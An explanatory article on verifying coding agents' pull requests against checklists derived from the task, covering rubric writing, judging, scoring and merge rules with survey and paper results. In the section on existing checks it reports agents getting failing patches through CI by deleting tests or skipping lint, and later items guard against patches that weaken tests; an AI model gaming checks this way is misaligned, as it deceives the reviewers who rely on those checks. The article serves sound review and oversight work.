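# Checking a coding agent's changes against a checklist derived from the task

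## What is checked before an agent's change is merged

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to change software. A person gives it a task in ordinary language, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature. The agent searches the code, edits files, runs tests and returns a proposed change. Someone then has to decide whether to merge the change into the software.

A software team can decide whether to merge an agent's change by checking it against a checklist derived from the task. A model, or sometimes a person, turns the task into a list of pass-or-fail statements that a correct change should satisfy. A judge, which may be a model, a program or a person, then decides whether the change meets each one. Teams already run several other checks before they accept a change, so the value of a checklist depends on what those checks leave undecided.

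### From task to merge

Developers keep their code in a repository, which stores the files and every earlier version of them. Work usually begins with an issue or ticket, a short written description of something to fix or add. Assigning the issue to a coding agent starts a session, in which the model picks an action, such as searching for a function or running a test. The software around the model carries out the action and returns the result, and the model picks the next one. AI Engineer's *AI Coding Agents*, an overview from a conference organiser, contrasts this with earlier coding assistants, which suggested code while the programmer decided where it went and directed the checks. The agent that writes the change is called the author agent.

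The session produces a patch, or diff, which is the set of lines the agent proposes to add and remove. The agent submits the patch as a pull request, a request to merge it into the shared code. The pull request has a description and a page for comments. Opening it normally triggers continuous integration (CI), a service that builds the new version of the software and runs automated checks on it. One or more reviewers then read the patch, comment on particular lines, and approve it, reject it or wait for a revision. Li et al. (2026) reproduce a small example in which GitHub's Copilot agent opened a pull request, a human reviewer commented, and the agent addressed the comment in a follow-up commit (a saved set of changes).

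Merging adds the patch to the code that everyone else builds on, and teams differ on who may allow it. In the GitHub workflow that AI Engineer describes, the agent cannot merge its own pull request. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports two opposite rules. The company StrongDM tells its agents that humans must not review the code, while guidelines from the Debian project and the security foundation OWASP require human review of every pull request. Teams also differ on which checks are merge gates, meaning checks that block the merge if they fail. All other checks are advisory.

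### What the existing checks cover

An example from AI Engineer helps distinguish the checks. A function returns a complete list of records. The task is to make it return one page at a time, together with a cursor, a value that the caller sends back to get the next page. Suppose there are three records, A, B and C, the first page holds A and B, and another part of the program still needs the whole list because it exports all the records.

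Linters and type checkers apply fixed rules to the code without running it. A linter enforces conventions such as formatting, and a type checker confirms that each part of the program receives the kind of data it is written to handle. These checks take little computing time, and GitLab, which sells a platform for hosting and reviewing code, recommends running them as close to the moment of writing as possible. In the example, a type checker could flag an export routine that is still written for a plain list. But if the author agent edits the routine to read the records from the first page, the code passes the type checker even though the export now leaves out record C without an error.

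Tests run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones. Existing tests guard against regressions (changes that break something that used to work), and new tests cover the new behaviour. A test that requests the first page and receives A, B and a cursor will correctly pass here, but it provides no evidence about the export because it exercises only the first page. If the author agent writes both the code and the tests, the same wrong assumption can end up in both, and the tests will pass despite it.

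Researchers knew that a patch could pass its tests without being correct before language models wrote patches. AI Engineer recounts a 2015 audit by Qi, Long, Achour and Rinard of patches generated by automated repair programs. Some passed the intended tests but failed on new inputs, often because the repair had removed functionality that the program needed. The field calls a patch "plausible" if it passes the tests and "correct" if it actually does the job. Coding agents add another way for an incorrect patch to pass. In *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them*, GitHub warns that an agent whose patch fails CI sometimes gets it through by deleting tests or skipping the lint step.

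Human reviewers judge whether the change is sensible and look for defects. Newman and colleagues list other purposes of review, including spreading knowledge of the code and sharing ownership. A reviewer who knows about the export routine may well notice that record C has gone missing, but one who doesn't, or who has only ten minutes, may not. GitHub's guide gives examples of code that compiles and passes every test but is still wrong, such as off-by-one errors in pagination and missing permission checks on paths that no test exercises. It recommends picking the most critical path in the patch and tracing it from input to output.

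The remaining check is whether the patch does everything this particular task asked and nothing harmful besides. Rules that apply to every patch cannot establish this, and tests cover only the requirements that someone thought to test. Reviewers can judge it, but they first have to work out what the task required, and agents seem to have made that harder. Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in July and August 2026. Among those who could compare with the period before AI-assisted authoring, 56% agreed that they now spend more effort verifying that pull requests address the right problem, and 15% disagreed. More respondents also reported an increase than a decrease in authors who could not explain their own changes (49% against 26%).

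### How much agent-written code awaits review

The number of patches that need this kind of attention is growing quickly. GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026), found that more than 40% of the pull requests opened in September 2026 began with an agent's draft, up from 17% in March. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) gives the September count as 110 million, roughly six times the March figure. These figures count pull requests opened, not those still waiting to be merged. Using the same GitHub data, the Japanese technology site @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026) reports that 90% of agent-started pull requests merged within two weeks, compared with roughly 86% of the rest.

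The pull requests do get merged, but it is less clear how closely anyone reads them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company that had set out to double its merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, the company's pull requests had reached 3.1 times their early-2025 volume, while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote any comment also fell, from about 39% to about 21%.

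He and colleagues found no rise in the share of pull requests that undo earlier work. They read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though they note that such measures miss many defects. The company was also an unusually favourable setting for AI tools, with no limits on their use. Still, lighter human review appears elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that in open-source repositories for AI research and development, people reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points.

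### The method in four steps

Checking against a task-derived checklist puts the leftover question into a form that someone, or some model, can answer piece by piece.

1. Derive the items. The checklist writer, a model or a person, reads the task and preferably the repository too, and writes down what a correct patch should satisfy. Each statement is an item. For the paging task, one item might be that the function returns a single page and a cursor. Another might be that every caller needing the full list follows the cursors to the last page, and a third that the patch removes or weakens no existing test.
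2. Gather evidence. The judge reads the patch and the code around it, runs the program or its tests, or does both.
3. Give a verdict on each item. In the example the first and third items pass. The second fails, because the export routine stops after the first page.
4. Act on the verdicts. The team can block the merge, send the failed item back to the author agent for repair, or ask a person to look.

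Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) built and tested a version of this at Scale AI in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*. An agent with access to the repository wrote the checklist and weighted each item from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (must have). A second model then read each candidate patch and marked every item as met or unmet, without running any code. The patch's score was the total weight of the items it met divided by the total weight of all items. If the three paging items had weights of 3, 3 and 2, the patch that loses record C would score 5 out of 8, or about 0.63.

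They had practical reasons for reading patches instead of running them. Running code requires a working environment for every task, which is hard to set up at scale, and generated tests can be brittle or fail to tell good patches from bad ones. They accepted that judgments made without running the code can be less reliable, and relied on the checklist's grounding in the repository to make up some of the difference. They used the scores to choose the best of 16 candidate patches for the same task, which requires only that better patches score higher. A team deciding whether to merge is judging a single patch, and knowing that the export is broken is much more informative than a score of 0.63.

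### Standing checklists and general AI review

Many teams already have a review checklist, but it usually applies the same questions to every patch. In GitHub's guide, Andrea Griffiths describes automating her own. Her workflow checks each patch against a fixed list and blocks the merge if it finds a critical problem. The list includes authentication on administrator endpoints, whether the tests run, and safe handling of environment variables. A list like this lets a team apply what it learned from earlier changes to later ones. It would not catch the missing record C, since nobody writes a standing rule about one export routine.

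The two kinds of list can overlap. Raghavendra and colleagues had their agent include items against weakening tests or making broad, unrelated edits, which would be just as appropriate on a standing list. A team can reasonably use both a standing list, for what should hold for every patch, and a derived list, for what the particular task requires.

In general AI code review, a model reads the patch and reports whatever problems it notices. Griffiths says Copilot's reviewer catches style inconsistencies, obvious logic errors, missing error handling and type mismatches, and she recommends running it before a human starts reading. By her account, it has processed more than 60 million reviews. A short or empty list of comments is hard to interpret. If the reviewer posts nothing about the export routine, the routine may be fine, or the model may never have considered it. With a checklist, the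 judge gives a verdict on every item, including those that pass, so a person can at least see which requirements it was supposed to examine.

That difference matters because AI reviewers miss things. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 54% of respondents said that AI comments failed to catch all the important issues at least half the time. Developers who used AI for review were also no less likely than those who didn't to struggle with the volume of pull requests, although most felt that it had improved the speed and quality of their own reviews. A checklist can also miss problems, because the judge may never look beyond its items, whereas an open-ended reviewer might find a problem that the list leaves out.

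### Where the idea comes from

Most of what goes into a task-derived checklist predates coding agents. Software teams have long written acceptance criteria, which are testable conditions for the behaviour a task requests. AI Engineer gives the example of a publishing system. If a user publishes their own draft, the article becomes available, but if they try to publish someone else's, the system refuses and leaves the draft unchanged. Teams pair such criteria with a "definition of done", which adds requirements beyond the behaviour itself, such as required checks and a completed review. A task-derived checklist often contains both kinds of item.

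Reviewing code with a checklist comes from code inspection, which Michael Fagan described at IBM in 1976. Inspection was a formal process with scheduled meetings and assigned roles, and inspectors used checklists of common errors. Newman and colleagues explain that modern code review developed as a lighter alternative in which reviewers comment in their own time.

Using models for these checks came from research on grading model output. Many tasks have no single right answer to compare against, so researchers broke quality down into a list of explicit criteria, called a rubric, and had a model judge each one separately. Raghavendra and colleagues built on this work, but argued that a rubric written from the problem description alone tends to miss the codebase's interfaces and conventions, so their agent explores the repository before it writes anything.

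GitLab recommends settling acceptance criteria before implementation begins, so that reviewers can ask whether the code satisfies the agreed behaviour instead of whether it looks reasonable. A model-written checklist makes this practical for tasks where nobody wrote criteria. Traditionally, the people requesting a change agree on the criteria, but here a model chooses them by inferring what those people want from a ticket that may be two sentences long. In the paging example, the ticket may not mention the export routine.

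## Writing the checklist from the task and the repository

If a ticket doesn't mention a relevant part of the code, such as an export routine, the checklist writer has to find it in the repository. The writer then has to state the requirement precisely enough for a judge to apply it but loosely enough that any correct patch passes, whatever its approach, and these two aims often conflict.

### The procedure in order

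1. Freeze the task text. Save the ticket as it stands, together with any answers the requester gave in the comments, and write every item against that copy.
2. Inspect the repository as it stood before the change. Note the exact version, then read the functions the ticket names, the code that calls them and the existing tests. A writer who has already seen the patch may end up describing the patch instead of the task.
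3. Write atomic items, each checking one thing. "Returns one page and keeps the export complete" should be two items, because a patch can do the first and fail the second.
4. Weight the items from 1 to 3.
5. Remove or rewrite any item that a correct alternative patch would fail.
6. Have a person approve the list before the author agent starts coding.

Two papers describe how to automate most of this. Raghavendra and colleagues at Scale AI published the basic method in January 2026. Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues at the software company Faros AI adapted it in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026), mainly to stop it penalising correct patches. Neither group had people approve the checklists, so there is less evidence for that last step.

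### How Scale AI's agent writes a list

Raghavendra and colleagues started from SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model browse a repository, edit files and run shell commands. They gave the model new instructions to act as an expert code reviewer and, without solving the task, create a single file containing the checklist items. The main experiments used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a limit of 30 turns and one tool call per turn.

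Following the prompt, the agent first finds and reads code relevant to the task, then considers what a solution would need, studies how the project organises its code, and writes the checklist items. It saves them in YAML, a text format that other programs can read, and checks that the file loads. The agent works with a copy of the repository from before the fix. It can read the existing tests, but not the human fix, the version history or the hidden tests later used to judge whether a patch is correct. One checklist took about 23 model calls and cost about $0.25.

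Every item belongs to one of four groups, which the paper calls axes. The examples below paraphrase a list for a bug in Matplotlib, a Python plotting library, that could crash the program when saving a figure with a small inset plot.

| Axis | Items | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| File change | 4–8 | Whether the edits are small, local and sufficient | The fix stays within the method that positions the inset |
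| Spec alignment | 3–6 | Whether the patch does what the task asks | The code in the bug report no longer causes the error |
| Integrity | 3–6 | Whether the patch avoids cheating and collateral damage | The patch does not weaken or skip the existing inset tests |
| Runtime | 3–6 | Whether the code implies the right behaviour when it runs | The inset keeps its correct size and position |

The ranges add up to between 13 and 26 items, and the Matplotlib list has 22. The method can include a runtime axis without ever running the patch because the prompt specifies behaviour that leaves evidence in the code, such as a specific error type, an old option that still works, or the absence of unbounded loops and network calls.

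The agent also assigns each item a weight, which is added to the score if the item is met. If three items all check that the crash has gone, the crash therefore counts three times. To avoid this, the prompt tells the agent to score each behaviour only once. It also tells the agent to make sure the items together cover the whole task, and suggests splitting most items that contain the word "and".

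The prompt also requires each item to make sense by itself. The judge sees the task text, the patch and the items, but not the repository, so each item must include any facts about the repository that the judge needs and can't get from the task or the patch. Suppose the author agent changes the paging function and never opens the file that contains the export. The patch then doesn't mention the export, and the judge can't apply an item such as "all callers handle paging correctly". An item that reads "the nightly export in `reports.py`, which currently writes everything `list_records` returns, still writes every record" gives the judge the missing fact.

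### What repository access adds

Raghavendra and colleagues had the same model write lists from the problem description alone to see what the exploration contributed. They print two pairs of items for comparison, which are lightly edited here.

| Written from the description alone | Written after inspecting the repository |
|---|---|
| Targets code paths handling relational operators in the parser without touching unrelated operators | Adds a `visit_Compare` method to the `EvaluateFalseTransformer` class |
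| Modifies the kbd role implementation file that contains HTML generation logic | Modifies the `KeyboardTransform` class in `transforms.py` |

For the first grounded item, the agent listed the project's parsing files and read about a hundred lines of one of them. For the second, it searched the code for "kbd", a markup label for keyboard keys, and opened the file it found. With the vague versions, the judge must decide which code paths handle relational operators (comparisons such as "less than"). According to the paper, such ambiguity can lead a judge to pass patches it should fail.

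They measured the effect on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, each with tests that decide whether a patch resolves it. For each issue, they again kept the highest-scoring of 16 patches. Without repository access, the share of issues resolved fell by 4.0 percentage points (from 40.6%) on patches from Qwen3-32B, an open-weight Alibaba model, and by 1.4 points (from 54.2%) on patches from the related coding model Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B.

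These losses are modest, and the smaller one is within the margin of about 2.2 points that the paper gives for the 54.2% figure. But the test may understate the value of repository access to a team with private code. SWE-bench Verified draws on well-known public projects, and Sonnet 4.5 may have learned their file and class names in training. A model that has never seen a company's code lacks that knowledge. A checklist can also work well for choosing among 16 patches and still omit a requirement that all 16 violate.

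### How much the writer model matters

The choice of writer model made a larger difference. Raghavendra and colleagues kept the Qwen3-Coder patches and the judge fixed and changed only the model that wrote the lists. With lists from Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro, the selected patches resolved about 54% of issues. Lists from Qwen3-Coder or Meta's Code World Model gave about 45%, and lists from Qwen3-32B about 43%. Picking one of the 16 patches at random would have resolved 39.6%, so lists from the strongest models added roughly 14 points and those from the weakest added 3 or 4.

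Some of that gap comes from missing or unreadable lists, which gave every patch a score of zero and so couldn't be used to choose between patches. Sonnet 4.5 produced a usable list for 97.8% of issues, Qwen3-32B for 74.6% and Code World Model for 69.4%. List length probably contributed too. Sonnet 4.5 averaged more than 20 items, about twice as many as Qwen3-32B, although Gemini 3 Pro did well without following that pattern.

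Scoring the fixes that human developers merged against a model's checklists catches only some of the models that write bad checklists. Merged fixes scored an average of 0.82 on Sonnet 4.5's lists and 0.67 on Qwen3-32B's. However, they scored 0.80 on Qwen3-Coder's lists, which were much worse than Sonnet's at selecting patches. A list that requires very little gives high scores to correct patches and to many wrong ones.

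Stronger models have appeared since, so the ranking is of limited use. A team that wants a small, cheap model to write its checklists can also train one. The same group trained Qwen3-32B on 2,000 of Sonnet 4.5's checklist-writing sessions. The trained model made fewer formatting errors than the untrained one, and its checklists were better for selecting patches.

### Items that any correct patch can satisfy

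Grounding keeps checklist items from being vague, but it can make them over-specified, meaning that they require one implementation when the task allows others. The item asking for a `visit_Compare` method in one particular class is easy to judge, but it would fail a patch that handled comparisons correctly somewhere else. When a team uses the list as a merge gate, a single over-specified must-have can block a correct patch.

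Gerek and colleagues wanted the score to measure how much of a task a patch completes, regardless of which solution its author chose. They kept the four axes and the three weights but added a long set of instructions for the checklist writer. Any correct implementation must be able to satisfy every item. Items may not specify a location, a function name or a method of solution unless the task does. Where an item has to mention a place, the prompt suggests wording such as "anywhere in the diff" or a choice of several reasonable places.

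The instructions also limit the weights. Before giving an item a 3, the writer has to check whether a patch could omit it and still do the task correctly. If so, the item cannot be a must-have. Items that ask for new tests, documentation or changelog entries get a weight of 1 at most. This cap matters for items like one in a Scale AI list that requires a new test in a named file. A team may well want that test, but a patch without it can still fix the bug.

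The final wording of the prompt came from an automated search. A program revised a handwritten prompt and tried each revision on tasks that had patches with known test results. It favoured prompts whose lists gave full marks to patches that passed the tests and lower marks to those that failed. A single over-specified item can deny a correct patch full marks, so this criterion works against prompts that produce such items.

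Gerek and colleagues see signs that the revised prompt still produced some over-specified checklist items. Among patches that passed the tests, those whose code resembled the developers' own fix scored 0.87 on average, while those written differently scored 0.78, and the gap was widest on the file-change axis. They note that this gap does not identify the faulty items. They report no direct comparison with checklists from the original prompt, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

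The prompt may be the cause. It combines the new instructions with a template carried over from Scale AI, which still requires the writer to tie every item to exact paths and symbols. The two rules conflict whenever a task has several solutions. A reasonable way to reconcile them is to name existing things that the patch must respect, such as a caller, a public function or a documented error. The writer should let the author agent choose the names of new functions and where to make the edits.

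### Recognising vague and over-specified items

The checklist's writer can find an over-specified item by sketching a second correct patch and checking whether it would pass. One of the paging items suggested earlier, which requires every caller needing the full list to follow the cursors to the last page, is over-specified. A patch could instead add an internal function that returns all the records and have the export call that. The export would be complete, but the patch would fail the item. Both patches would pass the item "The export still writes every record".

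A checklist item is vague if two careful people with the same evidence could reach different verdicts on it. A team can also find vague items by running the judge several times on the same patch and looking for verdicts that change. Raghavendra and colleagues judged 100 items written by Sonnet 4.5 and 100 written by Qwen3-32B, five times each. The verdict changed at least once for 2% of Sonnet 4.5's items and 9% of Qwen3-32B's. Repeated judging will not expose an over-specified item, though, because an item that demands a particular function name, for example, is very clear.

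Published lists contain examples of both faults:

| Item | What is wrong | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Raghavendra and colleagues: changes stay between lines 1218 and 1230 of one file in Django, a web framework | A correct fix elsewhere fails | Delete it, since other items already state the required behaviour |
| Raghavendra and colleagues: the patch edits Matplotlib's `figure.py` to make figures saveable | Another item on the same list allows a fix in a different class | Keep only the item that allows both |
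| Gerek and colleagues: the patch uses Django's internal `_meta_ordering` attribute to find default sort fields | The issue asks for a result and never mentions the attribute | Require that default sort fields stay out of the grouping |
| Raghavendra and colleagues: existing code that uses inset plots continues to work | Too broad for a judge to confirm from the patch | Name a function or caller and what must stay the same |

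The `_meta_ordering` item had a weight of 3, despite the instructions, and the same list already had an item stating the result the issue wanted. This kind of overlap is common enough to suggest a shortcut. If one item describes a mechanism and another describes its purpose, the first can be deleted.

Raghavendra and colleagues identify other kinds of low-value item that are worth removing: style complaints with no effect on behaviour, repeats of other items, constraints the task doesn't need, and items that contradict the task description. They had GPT-5 classify failed items on patches that had passed the tests but scored below 0.7. It put 46% of them in low-value categories, which include these and over-specification. This figure relies on one model's assessment of another model's work, but it suggests that a generated list needs pruning before it is used to block changes.

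How far to rewrite an item depends on what the judge can do. Gerek and colleagues use a judge that only reads the patch, so in their prompt they forbid items that assert results that aren't visible in the text, such as a numerical output, and ask for items about visible features of the code instead. But such items easily become tied to one implementation. If the judge can run the program, "the export still writes every record" is the better item, because the judge can create three records, run the export and count the records in the output. For a judge that only reads, the item might say that the patch lets the export reach records beyond the first page, through either the cursors or a separate function.

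### How many items to write

Scale AI's prompt sets a range for each axis whatever the size of the task. Gerek and colleagues instead gave the writer a target that grows with the task:

N = min(60, round(8 + L/12))

Here N is the number of items and L is the number of lines added or removed in the reference patch, the fix that the project's developers merged. For L = 7, the median in SWE-bench Verified, 8 + 7/12 is about 8.6, so the target is 9 items. For L = 120, the target is 18. The cap of 60 takes effect only above roughly 600 changed lines, and the largest reference patch in the benchmark changed 232. The writer treats the target as approximate and distributes the items over the axes as the task requires. In practice, the lists had between 8 and 24 items, with a median of 10.

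They chose this rule after comparing three rules on 44 tasks from Sphinx, a documentation tool. They used AUROC to measure how well each set of lists separated correct patches from incorrect ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct patch scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

| Rule | Average number of items | Range | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
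| The writer decides | 12.3 | 10–16 | 0.754 |
| 8 + 6 ln L | 22.8 | 9–39 | 0.754 |
| min(60, round(8 + L/12)) | 10.4 | 9–19 | 0.751 |

Doubling the number of items made no visible difference. They picked the last rule because it tracked the size of the change most closely, used the fewest items and gave the most consistent scores when they repeated the judging. The comparison covers one project and mostly small changes, so it provides little evidence of how many items a large feature needs.

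Nobody has solved a live task yet, so it has no reference patch and L has no value. Gerek and colleagues acknowledge that live tasks would need a rule that does not depend on the solution. Using the length of the author agent's own patch instead would be a mistake, because the checklist could not be written until the coding was finished, and a bloated patch would lead to a longer checklist. The simplest option is to let the writer decide how many items to include, which separated good patches from bad ones equally well on the Sphinx tasks. However, the number of items then hardly varied with the size of the change. For a larger task, a sensible correction is to check that the list has an item for each separate behaviour in the ticket and each caller found during the inspection.

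### Checking the specification first

Neither the ticket nor the repository can settle a question that the requester never considered. In the paging example, a model can find the export routine in the code, but the code may not specify the page size or what should happen when a cursor has expired. The model then has to guess or leave the matter off the checklist. The alternative is to look for such gaps in the specification and have someone fill them before writing the checklist.

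GitHub's Spec Kit is a set of commands for working this way with a coding agent. According to its *Quick Start Guide*, the user first states what to build and why, and the `specify` command turns that into a specification. The `clarify` command asks about anything unclear in the specification and adds the answers to it. The `plan` command produces the technical design, and `checklist` then generates a list for checking that the specification is complete, clear and consistent. An earlier version of the guide placed this check before the technical plan.

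A Spec Kit checklist examines the requirements, not the code. The guide calls its items "unit tests for your requirements". A copy of the command's instructions in skills.sh's *speckit-checklist* calls for questions such as whether the specification gives "prominent display" a definite size and position, and rules out items such as confirming that a button works. One user's *Specification Quality Checklist* (2026) includes checks that every requirement is testable and unambiguous, that success criteria are measurable, and that no markers requesting clarification remain. GitHub warns that ticking these items does not mean the implementation is finished. A separate command, `converge`, compares the code with the specification afterwards.

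A specification that passes such a check is a much better starting point for a checklist of the patch. The paging task shows what each source can contribute:

| Source of the items | Example of an item it can supply | What it may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket alone | The function returns one page and a cursor | The export routine |
| Ticket and repository | The nightly export still writes every record | What to do with an expired cursor |
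| Specification checked for gaps | An expired cursor produces a clear error | Callers that nobody mentioned while writing the specification |

The last row shows why a checked specification does not replace inspecting the repository. People can write complete, consistent requirements for paging without remembering that the export exists. The best list would come from doing both, with the clarified specification as the frozen task text. No measurements support this recommendation yet. The Scale AI and Faros AI experiments used existing issue descriptions unchanged, and GitHub's guide has no data on whether its checks improve the resulting code.

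The extra step also takes the requester's time, which a small bug fix may not justify. GitHub offers a shorter path for smaller features that skips the clarifying questions and the checklist, and keeps the full path for production features. The earlier GitHub guide also recommended the full path for any work with meaningful ambiguity. Ambiguity is probably the better test, because a two-line ticket about permissions may need more questions than a long one about page layout.

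### Approving the list before coding starts

Both papers suggest that human review would probably improve the checklists. Raghavendra and colleagues suggest light editing, reusable templates and prompts aimed at common faults. Gerek and colleagues mention a 2025 study by Shi and colleagues in which developers revised generated checklists. An automated judge agreed with human raters more often when it used the revised checklists than when it used the originals. The raters also used the revised checklists, which explains some of the difference.

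The approver should write down the main requirements before opening the generated list, because reading the list first makes it easy to remove bad items but hard to notice missing ones. Comparing two generated lists is also a cheap way to find requirements that one of them left out, since each list costs around $0.25. When Gerek and colleagues generated three lists for each of 100 tasks, the lists had nearly the same average length but contained somewhat different items, and the score of the same patch differed by about 0.11 on average from one list to another.

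The list must be approved before coding starts to stay independent of the patch. Once a patch exists, people may be tempted to drop an item that the patch fails or reword one so that it passes. GitHub's Spec Kit includes a similar pause. Its `implement` command prompts for confirmation before proceeding if any checklist item is unticked. The team should keep the approved list fixed while the agent works. If the requester changes the task, the team needs a new frozen text and a new list, and should rescore any earlier patches before comparing them with later ones.

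## Deciding whether the change meets each item

After the author agent returns a patch, the judge gives a verdict on each item in the approved list. It can read the patch, run the changed software, or do both. Reading takes little effort and works in any repository. Running the software requires a working environment, but it shows what the software does and not just what the code appears to do. Most checklists contain some items suited to reading and others suited to running, so it makes sense to choose a method for each item when approving the list.

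### Choosing between reading and running

The right method depends on where the evidence is. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) argues that a judge that sees only the submitted work and the criteria may not have the evidence needed to decide. One of its examples is a patch that someone has to run to verify. Without that evidence, the judge has to rely on its prior beliefs and may penalise a valid approach because the approach is unfamiliar.

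As Gerek and colleagues tell their checklist writer, a diff can show an added condition but not a numerical result. For the paging task, the division between reading and running might look like this:

| Item | Method | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The patch skips or deletes no existing test | Read | The changes to test files |
| No code still calls the old listing function | Read, with a search of the repository | The search results |
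| The program builds | Run | The build log |
| The nightly export still writes every record | Run | The records in the output file |
| An expired cursor produces a clear error | Both | The error from a run, and a reader's view of its wording |
| The "next" button disappears on the last page | Run | A screenshot |

### A judge that only reads

The simplest judge, described earlier, is a single call to a model with no tools. The prompt includes the task text, the diff and all the items, but not the repository. Gerek and colleagues leave out the weights and axes because showing the judge which items are must-haves might change how it grades them. The median cost is about half a cent per call.

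Raghavendra and colleagues also show the judge the author agent's changes but not the session that produced them, because earlier research had found that an agent's written reasoning can unduly influence a judge.

The whole patch has to fit in the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. Eight of the 7,299 patches that Gerek and colleagues collected were too long. Six included generated build files, and two included a large installation script. A team can leave the contents of such files out of the judge's input but should still list their names, because adding the files to the repository may itself be a mistake.

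The alternative is to call the judge model separately for each item. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for a benchmark that Scale AI published in May 2026. The benchmark's 284 tasks cover answering questions about code, writing tests and refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does). For each item, the judge answers yes or no and writes a justification. It has to reread the patch every time, but its verdict on one item cannot influence the next.

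Their judge's instructions for refactoring tasks also settle some points of interpretation that are worth copying:

- The judge decides only whether the item is true of the patch, not whether the behaviour is desirable.
- If an item contains several checks, all of them must hold.
- Anything after "such as" is an example. If an item suggests one location for a shared package, a patch that puts the package somewhere else still meets it.
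- For an item about something the patch should avoid, the judge reports whether the patch does it, and separate code turns that answer into a pass or fail.

Rules like these help because judges overlook requirements in an item and add others of their own. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) gives examples of both. One item required similar tests to be parameterised, or written as one test that runs on several inputs. The judge passed the item because some tests worked this way, overlooking the repetitive ones that remained. Another item required the answer to describe a filter. The answer did, but the judge failed it for not explicitly calling the filter a necessary safeguard. If the judge has to cite the lines behind its verdict, a reader can spot either mistake fairly quickly.

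### Turning verdicts into a score

Both checklist papers score a patch in the way described earlier, which as a formula is:

S = Σ(wᵢ × sᵢ) / Σwᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of item i, and sᵢ is 1 if the patch meets the item and 0 if it doesn't. S therefore runs from 0 to 1. The following invented checklist for the paging task has weights of 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1, and the patch breaks the export:

| Item | Weight | Verdict | Points |
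|---|---|---|---|
| Following the cursors returns every record once | 3 | Met | 3 |
| The nightly export still writes every record | 3 | Unmet | 0 |
| An expired cursor produces a clear error | 2 | Met | 2 |
| The patch adds a test for paging | 1 | Met | 1 |
| The documentation describes the cursor | 1 | Met | 1 |
| Total | 10 | | 7 |

The score is 7/10, or 0.7, although the patch fails a must-have and would lose data every night. A second patch that keeps the export complete, but gives a confusing error for expired cursors and leaves the documentation unchanged, also scores 0.7 (3 + 3 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 7 points). A team might well merge the second patch and fix the error message later, but it should not merge the one that loses data.

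Gerek and colleagues interpret a score of 0.8 as an estimate that the patch satisfies 80% of the requirements sampled for the task, weighted by importance. It is neither the probability that the patch will pass its tests nor the percentage of the work that is complete. They also advise against comparing raw scores across checklists, since two lists for the same task can sample different requirements.

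### Three rules for accepting a patch

A team that wants a yes-or-no answer can require a minimum score, a pass on every must-have item, or a pass on every item. The rules give different results for the two patches above and for a third that omits only the documentation:

| Patch | Score | Score of at least 0.7 | Every must-have | Every item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export loses records | 0.7 | Accept | Reject | Reject |
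| Confusing cursor error, no documentation | 0.7 | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| No documentation | 0.9 | Accept | Accept | Reject |

Raghavendra and colleagues used 0.7 as an acceptance threshold when they compared checklist scores with test results, but they did not propose it as a merge gate. A higher threshold would reject the broken export here, but a patch that fails a must-have can pass any fixed threshold more easily as the list grows. If W is the total weight, a patch that fails only one item, a must-have, scores 1 − 3/W. That is 0.7 when W is 10, but 0.9 when W is 30.

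Requiring a change to meet every item is too strict for most generated lists. Gerek and colleagues scored the 500 fixes that developers had merged, and only 59 (11.8%) met every item on their checklists. This rule would have rejected the other 441, and even a threshold of 0.5 would have rejected 47. Some of the failed items may be too specific, others may reflect real faults in the merged fixes, and the judge may have been wrong about the rest. The scores don't show how common each cause is.

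SWE Atlas does require answers to its questions about code to meet every item, but experts wrote those items and made all of them must-haves. Three other experts then reviewed the items, and the team removed any that at least two reviewers considered invalid, over-prescriptive or ambiguous.

For test writing and refactoring, SWE Atlas requires a change to meet every must-have item and reports the remaining items without counting them towards the result. This is probably also the best rule for deciding whether to merge a change, provided that no must-have is over-specified and no essential requirement has a weight of only 2.

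The number of must-haves also matters, because a single wrong verdict can reject the patch. Suppose, for illustration, that the judge wrongly fails 2% of the items that a patch meets, and that its errors are independent. With ten must-haves, the chance that it rejects a correct patch is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Real error rates need to be measured. A team should therefore give a weight of 3 only to items whose failure alone would justify blocking a merge. The average is still useful for ranking several patches for the same task.

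### Running the changed software

It is best to start with the easiest checks, such as building the patch, since a patch that doesn't build will fail everything else. Reading the patch is a poor substitute for running these checks. Gerek and colleagues' judge gave a high score to an Astropy patch that Python could not import. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite error. Its judge rejected 219 of 504 patches that had passed tests reproducing the bug. In five cases it cited compilation errors, although the patches had already run successfully in those tests.

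A syntax checker would settle some of these cases. It works on any repository in the same language without the project's full environment. A build can catch more, such as a missing dependency, but someone has to set up the environment first. In its course material on verification, Anthropic recommends giving the tests and the build one command each, which should return an error code on failure. It also suggests writing down what healthy output looks like so that the model can recognise it.

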